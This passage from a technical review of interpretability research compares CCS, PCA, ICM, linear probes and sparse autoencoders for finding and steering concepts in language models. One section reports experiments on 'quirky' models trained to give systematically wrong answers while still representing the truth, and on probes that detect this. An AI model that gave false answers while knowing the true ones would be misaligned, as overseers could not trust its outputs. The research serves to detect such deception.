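The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can use only features that the activations represent linearly, and a language model probably has no direction for even numbers of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the prompt, the model and the optimisation algorithm may affect which probe training finds, and that no argument guarantees it will be the one for truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reformulates CCS, also notes that every yes-no variable should be expected to show this kind of consistency. So the theorems refute the idea that the losses single out knowledge, but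 only experiments can show what CCS finds in a real model.

### Distracting the probe

Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews that CCS could classify well as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They trained each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had run CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

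When each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", the unsupervised methods did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. PCA and K-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. The results of CCS depended on the random seed, and many of its runs separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. A labelled probe still worked well, so the activations contained the right answers.

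The last word matters even though it is the same in both halves of a pair and should cancel out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* attributes this to models also representing combinations of features. Suppose an activation is 1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" occurs with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 for both the "positive" and the "negative" halves.

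| Last word | "Positive" half | "Negative" half | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |

The two halves of each pair now have opposite signs, as CCS requires, but the signs depend only on the last word.

Real datasets rarely contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so this result does not prove that the methods found a representation of her beliefs.

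In a subtler version, the prompt included examples of Alice classifying texts by topic and an explanation that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. It never included her opinion of the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers for companies while classifying other topics well. PCA and K-means were mostly accurate on both companies and the other topics.

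These effects depend on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, was more resistant to the random words. It took five statements of Alice's opinion to produce a clear effect, and accuracy stayed high with the prompt that described her dislike of capitalism. *Cluster-norm* later found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models tested. The experiments therefore show that CCS can fail badly, but not how often it fails on ordinary data.

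The wording of an ordinary prompt can also affect the results. Farquhar and colleagues tested TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. This made the unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla. If a method detected what the model knows, such an instruction should make little difference. A possible defence is that the instruction changes what the model works out, since Burns and colleagues assume that a model must actively evaluate an answer before CCS can read the result. Even so, the user must choose a prompt without knowing which one will reveal the model's knowledge.

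### Why CCS resembles PCA

PCA finds the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most, without using the rules of probability. If CCS benefited greatly from its consistency loss, it should do much better than PCA, but the gap in Burns and colleagues' results was only 1.1 percentage points. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. This comparison is not conclusive, because two methods that both tracked truth would also tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

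*Cluster-norm* gives a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let X and Y be the positions of the two halves along some direction. After normalisation both have an average of 0, so

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The squares are large when both halves are far from 0, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. CCS therefore tends to favour the same kind of direction as PCA, one with a large and opposite effect on the two halves. Truth can have such an effect, but the combination of "positive" and "Banana" can have a larger one.

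### Removing the distraction

*Cluster-norm* is designed to remove distracting features before the probe is trained. It averages the activations of the two halves of each pair, clusters pairs with similar averages, and normalises each cluster separately.

In the example, the model presumably also has activations for the words "Banana" and "Shed" themselves. These are the same in both halves of a pair, so they remain in the pair's average, and the algorithm can use them to group the pairs by last word. Within the "Banana" group, the combined activation is always 1 for "positive" and always 0 for "negative", so subtracting the group's average for each leaves 0 everywhere and removes the distraction. The algorithm can't group the pairs by which half is true, because every pair has one true half and one false half, and its average is the same either way. The subtraction therefore doesn't remove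 truth.

The paper reports these accuracies for Mistral-7B, another language model, with film reviews.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

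Cluster normalisation helped a lot in three of the four cases, and it needs no truth labels or list of possible distractions. But accuracy still depends on the prompt. On a set of common misconceptions, the average accuracy of CCS was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt asked for the answers of a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 0.65 and 0.76.

The clustering step can't remove a feature that, like truth, reverses between the two halves. One example is "most people would agree with this answer", because if most people agree with "yes", they disagree with "no". The beliefs of any character that a model can imitate also reverse this way. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods, even ones that add more consistency rules, since a character's beliefs can obey those rules too.

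Farquhar and colleagues also consider Burns's 2022 reply that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Their objection seems reasonable, but neither side has counted these features, and a model may represent some beliefs much more prominently than others.

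Labelled probes share some of this difficulty. Their labels record what people know, and no one yet has a way to establish what a model knows. If people are wrong about a question, a labelled probe may learn to reproduce their mistake.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

A harder test needs a model that gives false answers while still representing the true ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 datasets. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained "Bob".

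The main test uses Bob's hardest questions. This imitates a situation in which people cannot trust the model's answers or check them. Mallen and colleagues measure how far each probe closes the gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor:

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, comes from probes trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling of 0.87 comes from labelled probes trained and tested in Alice's contexts. The table's last column converts each share back into an approximate AUROC.

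| Probe | Training examples | Share of gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

Probes trained only on truthful answers to easy questions can still find the truth when the model gives false answers to hard ones. A labelled probe trained on Bob's contexts recovered 98 per cent of the gap, so almost all the correct information was present even there.

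CCS worked fairly well when trained on easy questions with truthful answers, but people could label those questions anyway. It did far worse when trained on all questions, even though the appeal of an unsupervised method is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

CCS and PCA did have one advantage over labelled probes. Labelled probes sometimes switched to predicting the model's false output for Bob in the later layers, but CCS and PCA rarely did, and their performance on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's hard ones. A user could therefore check such a probe on easy questions and have some confidence in the result, although many of the probes would fail the check.

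CCS was also sensitive to variety in the prompts. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 0.67 of the gap when all questions used the same template, but none of it when each question's template was picked at random from ten or more. Ending every template with the same question about factual correctness raised the share to 0.52. The labelled probe on contrast pairs still recovered 0.83 of the gap with the mixed templates.

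Mallen and colleagues used labelled questions to decide which side of each CCS direction meant "true". To test how much this step alone can achieve, they drew ten million random directions and chose each one's sign in the same way. Directions that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common. Some of a CCS probe's accuracy may therefore come from the labels used to choose its sign, so random directions are a better baseline than guessing.

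### Using the model's outputs instead

Later work on "unsupervised elicitation" has the same aim as CCS but often ignores the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which asks a language model to label a whole set of claims as true or false in a way that makes sense to the model. ICM looks for the labels that maximise

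score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the labels. With four claims, if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If the labels have no apparent pattern and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.77. The constant α sets the weight of this term.

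Labelling every claim "true" would also be very predictable, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

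On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school maths problems, models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels. ICM was about 80 per cent accurate at guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, compared with 60 per cent for people. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Another model scored the assistant's answers and rated them as good, on average, as those of an assistant trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

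These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but ICM produces labels rather than a direction, so it does not show where or how the network represents truth. It also relies on the model's output probabilities. If a model had learned to reproduce Bob's systematic errors, those errors might well predict each other, and ICM could return them as a coherent set of labels. A probe on the activations has a chance of finding information that the outputs don't reveal.

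| Method | What it uses | Correct answers needed to obtain predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | Output probabilities | None |
| ICM | Output probabilities | None |
| CCS and PCA on contrast pairs | Activations | Usually some, to decide which side means "true" |
| Probe trained on an easier task | Activations | Labels for the easier task |

ICM is also limited to concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. No unsupervised method could have succeeded, because nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated this preference. Likewise, ICM finds truth when truth is the pattern that the model most strongly associates with the prompt, and without labels the user can't easily tell whether it is.

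### Tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of both kinds under less convenient conditions. They used two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that is newer than those in the first CCS studies but well behind the strongest models of 2026. Instead of ICM, they tested a method that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

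They first added distractions to maths problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. In each problem, one solution chosen at random had a character's approval, extra punctuation or a different tense. The methods did worse as the distraction became more prominent.

Other tests used naturally occurring features, such as the political leaning of statements by public figures. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. This is more worrying than the failures with "Banana" and "Shed", because the distraction was already in the data and the prompt specified the right concept.

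Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of each answer, but someone looking for malicious computer commands may have a collection in which 99 or 100 per cent are safe. This imbalance is a problem for CCS because of the normalisation step. In the example with two activations, if the correct answer to every question is "yes", every "Yes" half is (5, 2) and every "No" half is (1, 0). Subtracting the averages then leaves (0, 0) in all cases, which removes the difference between true and false answers along with the effect of the final word.

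A third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. All the existing methods did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable across the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also gave the activation-based methods some help by using correct answers to choose the sign of the CCS and PCA directions and a layer where CCS worked well. Combining several unsupervised probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easier task, sometimes improved the results but did not solve the problem.

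Even a probe that works on ordinary questions may stop working later in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that directions for properties such as factuality can change their meaning as a conversation develops, and this also happened to successful CCS probes on Google's Gemma 3. The paper ran CCS 100 times and analysed only the 70 runs in which the probe classified at least 90 per cent of a held-out set of general factual questions correctly. Selecting those runs required labels, and the other 30 show that the starting point still matters on a newer model.

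## Which approach works better on the same task?

Methods that learn from labelled examples are usually better at detecting or changing a concept that somebody has already specified. Unsupervised methods are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. Most published comparisons test methods on specified concepts, because the results can be scored against right answers.

### Detecting a known concept

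*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, testing 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it.

The labelled methods learned each concept from 144 texts, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained it. Some test texts were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense.

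The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Labelled texts it used | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | With and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
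| Linear probe | With and without the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | With and without the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | With and without the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | With and without the concept | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | With the concept only | 0.652 | 0.105 |
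| LoRA | With the concept only | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and does not learn a concept direction.

The SAE scored far below the best method when each concept's latent was chosen by its description. Choosing the latent with the 144 labelled texts instead raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90 per cent of the gap. So the SAE usually had a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but often not the one whose description matched. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions are part of the problem, because they tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

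Counting words achieved 0.914 without using Gemma's activations, so the vocabulary of many of the artificial texts was evidently enough to identify the concept. The test therefore shows which tools can detect a concept, but a high score is weak evidence about how the network represents it.

In a second study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on the latents of an SAE for the same model, using the same labels. They also tried unbalanced classes, very few examples and wrong labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SAE classifier did not outperform the ordinary one in any of these settings. Poor descriptions of the latents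 cannot explain this result, because the classifiers were trained on labels and did not use descriptions.

Peng and colleagues point out that rebuilding the activations loses some information, so a classifier trained on the latents has less information to use. Latents could still help if they arranged the information so that a classifier needed fewer examples. The tests with little data were a fair test of this advantage, and SAEs did not show it. After these two studies, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

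### Steering toward a known concept

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the concept direction to its activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

A larger α makes the concept more prominent, but it also makes the answer less relevant to the user's request. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities and combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

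score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a model that ignores the question and repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests and tested the best one on five others.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions. Someone who only wants a certain kind of answer should probably use a prompt, but researchers can't use a prompt to test whether a particular direction affects the output.

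The linear probe was almost exactly as good as the difference of means at detection, but it scored less than half as much at steering. Pahde and colleagues' work on image classifiers suggests that this is because a probe's weights partly cancel out unrelated variation, so adding them to the activations also makes changes unrelated to the concept. Using labels to choose an SAE latent greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

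Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly revise the result for SAEs. They report that SAEs come close to LoRA's performance on AxBench when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. LoRA averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' results, so this would be a large improvement on the SAEs' earlier 0.165 and well above the difference of means, though still below prompting. The result suggests that SAEs contain better directions for steering than Wu and colleagues' selection found, but the new procedure relies on supervision to find them. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) leaves out SAEs and PCA, on the grounds that they may find interpretable concepts but cannot analyse a concept given in advance.

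Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested their retrieval method on ten AxBench concepts. A language model scored its steering about ten times as high as steering with SAEs. The method has no training stage, but it can compute a difference of means from examples that a language model has sorted, so it is in effect a labelled method with automated labelling.

### Is the difference of means unsupervised?

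*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares the difference of means, which it calls unsupervised, with logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe. It covers 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and negation, in six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each concept in each model, both methods learned from the same 400 texts and classified the same 100 others.

Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.965 for the difference of means. Henry concludes that the unsupervised method recovers roughly 97 per cent of what the supervised one achieves. This slightly overstates the share, because guessing scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, it is (0.965 − 0.5) / (0.998 − 0.5), or about 93 per cent. The gap also varied a lot. The median was only 0.008, but in the 22 combinations where the difference of means scored below 0.95, logistic regression did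 better by an average of 0.119.

The difference of means relies on examples that somebody has sorted by concept, so it is not unsupervised in the usual sense. Henry's data consist of pairs of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. The method needs labels showing which sentence is which, and these are the same labels that logistic regression uses.

An error in Henry's data shows how much these labels matter. For the concept "exfiltration", about 72 per cent of the pairs were originally labelled the wrong way round. Suppose that adding the concept always changes the activations by the same vector d. The average difference across the pairs is then 0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d, which points away from the concept. Henry had to correct the labels and recompute the direction.

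PCA on the differences between paired activations is closer to unsupervised. Swapping the two sentences reverses a difference but leaves it on the same line, so the method can find the line without knowing which sentence has the concept. It needs labels only to decide which direction along the line means "present", though somebody still has to choose the concept and collect pairs that differ in it, as with CCS. In Henry's tests, the difference of means beat it by just 0.007 at one choice of layer and 0.005 at another.

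The same caution applies to AxBench, where Wu and colleagues describe PCA as unsupervised but applied it only to texts that contained the concept. They found no significant difference when they used all the texts, so selecting texts this way probably helped little.

### Finding a concept nobody has listed

Peng and colleagues argue that these weak results do not count against SAEs as tools for discovery. In AxBench and the sparse-probing study, the researcher already has a concept, such as dogs, and asks whether a text mentions it. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concepts themselves, such as those that predict whether people will click on a headline.

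The answer may be a familiar concept. For example, someone can know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines attract clicks. A linear probe for surprise could confirm that link, but only after someone had thought to test for surprise.

Peng and colleagues are right that the benchmarks do not measure discovery. AxBench's concepts were all set in advance, so no method could score higher by finding a new one. They also acknowledge that some newer studies report good results for SAEs on known concepts.

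However, weak detection matters once a researcher names a discovery. If a latent called "surprise" does not respond reliably to surprise, its ability to predict clicks is weak evidence that surprise predicts them. This is a serious risk, since latents that researchers chose by description in AxBench had an average AUROC of 0.695. A researcher can reduce the risk by labelling some headlines for surprise and checking whether those labels also predict clicks.

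A fair test of discovery should compare SAEs with other ways of suggesting concepts, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did with 200 summaries of US Congress bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. They used each method to name a passage's five main concepts from its activations. A language model then judged how well the answers covered the passage and a human-written list of concepts. A retrieval method's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other two methods, an SAE and an "activation oracle", which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

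The test may have put the SAE at a disadvantage because it used activations averaged over a whole passage, while SAEs normally learn from individual tokens. It also used a general-purpose SAE, although a researcher could train one on the texts of interest. The result is still evidence against the idea that SAEs are especially good at discovery. Their ability to suggest concepts without labels is an advantage over linear probes, but other methods can do this too.

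### Discoveries in text, chess and medicine

Movva and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to generate hypotheses about collections of text. According to Balasubramanian and Feizi, the method trains an SAE for each collection and fits a regression that predicts an outcome from the latents. The outcomes included the attention news headlines received and partisanship in speeches to Congress. One latent from the speeches responded to complaints about inaction, such as "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do".

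The researchers supply the outcome but not the concepts. This is a good use of an SAE, because a person can read a short list of promising latents and test them separately. The testing is essential because if 1,000 latents have nothing to do with clicks, about 50 will still pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level. Even a latent that passes on new headlines may predict clicks without causing them, for example because headlines about protests appear during dramatic events.

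These hypotheses are about texts and readers, so testing them doesn't require showing that a language model uses the concept, which is one of the hardest problems in interpreting networks.

Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. Poupart (2024) explains the general approach in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*. From one position, the program's search produces a good sequence of moves and some worse ones. A linear probe then learns to tell activations from the good sequence apart from those from the worse ones.

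This method discovers concepts with a labelled probe. The program's own search provides the labels, "better" and "worse", so nobody has to specify a chess concept such as "attack" or "king safety". A probe can therefore find a concept nobody listed if the researcher has labels for something the concept helps to achieve. The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not exactly match the distinction between probes and SAEs.

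Teaching a concept to chess players is also a useful way to test it, because the concept doesn't need a name. If grandmasters choose better moves in new positions after studying examples of the concept, the examples must have taught them something. But researchers would have to rule out the effect of ordinary practice before attributing the improvement to the concept.

Poupart used SAEs to look for such concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. The SAE divides its latents into those that two sequences of moves share and those that distinguish them. Some latents seemed to respond to the safety of pieces or to threats from a rook, but Poupart picked these examples by hand. A classifier that used all the latents to identify the better sequences had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.57. If better and worse sequences were equally common, this is not much better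 than guessing. The latents may describe chess positions well without capturing what makes a plan good.

The medical example comes from *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026). Some images in a collection of skin lesion photographs contain coloured patches for calibrating the camera. In this collection, the patches are associated with benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless.

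S²COPE doesn't decompose a classifier's activations. A vision-language model looks at an unlabelled picture and proposes several descriptions of it. CLIP then scores each description by how well it matches that picture compared with others:

score = log(match with this picture / sum of matches with all pictures)

If "a bird" matches three pictures equally well, its score is log(1/3), or about −1.10. If "a bird with a red crest" matches them with strengths of 8, 1 and 1, its score is log(0.8), or about −0.22. Training makes the vision-language model more likely to produce high-scoring descriptions, and the process repeats ten times.

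The resulting concepts included the coloured patches. The patch concepts flagged 83.4 per cent of the pictures with patches, and 95.5 per cent of the flagged pictures did contain one. After Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged pictures from the training data and retrained the classifier, the error rate that patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9 to 59.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that the concept was relevant to the classifier's mistakes, but most of the errors remained. Researchers had studied the patches in this collection since at least 2020, so this was a rediscovery. A known answer lets researchers measure how many patches the method missed, but it doesn't show how often the method would find a problem that nobody knew about. Because S²COPE describes pictures, it can return concepts that a given classifier ignores, so the retraining experiment was necessary to connect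 the patches to the errors.

### Do discovered directions cover supplied ones?

Another way to compare the two approaches is to check whether an SAE contains the concepts that people would have supplied. For this purpose, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first gives a picture a score for each concept, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", and then predicts the class from those scores. In the original design, from Koh and colleagues (2020), people label the training pictures for every concept. The training loss has two parts:

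loss = error in the class + λ × error in the concepts

A user can see which concepts led to a prediction, but the list of concepts is fixed before training. Some later versions ask a language model to suggest concepts from the class names. Rao and colleagues' version uses the latents of an SAE.

Supplied concepts don't always make these predictions more accurate. Xiang and colleagues compared S²COPE with four earlier methods that build their concepts from class names or labels. S²COPE was more accurate on all eight datasets, by an average of 7.4 percentage points over the best of the four. The advantage was 13 points for classifying galaxies but only half a point for classifying signals from gravitational-wave detectors. Training the final classifier still required class labels.

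Rocchi and colleagues compare the directions themselves. They ask whether a direction v from a bottleneck model is a sum of SAE directions with no negative weights:

v = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, where every α is at least 0

The vectors that satisfy this condition form a cone. If the SAE's directions are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cone contains (1, 1), which is the sum of one third of each. It does not contain (1, 0), because that would require a coefficient of −1/3 on (1, 2). The closest direction in the cone is (2, 1), whose cosine similarity to (1, 0) is about 0.89, so the SAE can only approximate a concept whose direction is (1, 0).

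Coverage alone is too easy to achieve. The cone of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) contains every vector in the plane, even if none of the three directions is meaningful. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how few SAE directions each concept needs and how well the directions and their activity match. They report that no single measure is sufficient. Agreement with the bottleneck models was best at an intermediate level of sparsity, which could help researchers choose between SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well.

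This comparison can fail an SAE that has learned the right directions, because the bottleneck model's directions are the weights of a classifier. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, a good classifier for stripes had weights along (1, −1). An SAE that had learned how each concept changes the activations, (1, 0) for stripes and (1, 1) for brightness, would not contain (1, −1) in its cone, so it would fail the coverage test. Comparing how strongly the two models' concepts activate on the same pictures should avoid this problem, and Rocchi and colleagues' activation measure is meant for such cases.

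The supplied direction may also be unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs learned for the same concept from two collections of examples were almost at right angles, so an SAE could match one and miss the other. Rocchi and colleagues treat the bottleneck model as only a partial reference. They do not expect an SAE to match every supplied concept and do not penalise it for finding others.

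### Cost, coverage and errors

The cost of labels depends on who can provide them. AxBench's texts cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 texts for a concept cost less than one cent. Labelled texts for all 16,000 concepts in the SAE's list would cost less than $140, not including the cost of computing any directions. Avoiding labels is therefore not a strong reason to use an SAE for concepts that a language model can easily write about. It matters more when people have to label the examples by hand, as with the cell nuclei in the breast tissue study.

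Training an SAE also requires a lot of data. Balasubramanian and Feizi put the training data for a large public SAE at about a billion activations, and a language model then has to describe every latent. Their own database needed only about 3,900 documents.

| Approach | Labelling cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of means | Examples of each concept, from less than a cent to many hours of expert work | Only the concepts somebody supplies | Learns something else the examples share; misses unlisted concepts |
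| Concept bottleneck model | Labels for every concept, or a list from a language model | A list fixed before training | Leaves out concepts the task needs |
| SAE, latents chosen by description | No concept labels, but a description for each latent | Thousands of patterns, with no guarantee of any particular one | Wrong names; divided or missing concepts; different latents with another seed |
| SAE, latents chosen with labels | Descriptions optional; labelled examples of each concept | The supplied concepts that some latent happens to match | Detects a concept well but may steer badly |
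| Retrieval | None by people; a language model sorts the examples | Subjects that occur in the stored texts | Misses subjects that are rare in the database |
| S²COPE | None for the concepts, though CLIP learned from captions | Visual properties that a model can put into words | Lists concepts the classifier doesn't use |

Researchers can also combine the approaches, as Wu and colleagues did when they built AxBench. They took a list of concepts from an SAE, had a language model write examples of each one, and used labelled methods to learn new directions from the examples. These directions detected the concepts far better than the SAE latents the concepts came from. Wu and colleagues released such directions for the full list of 16,000 concepts, and a user can add another concept without retraining the rest.
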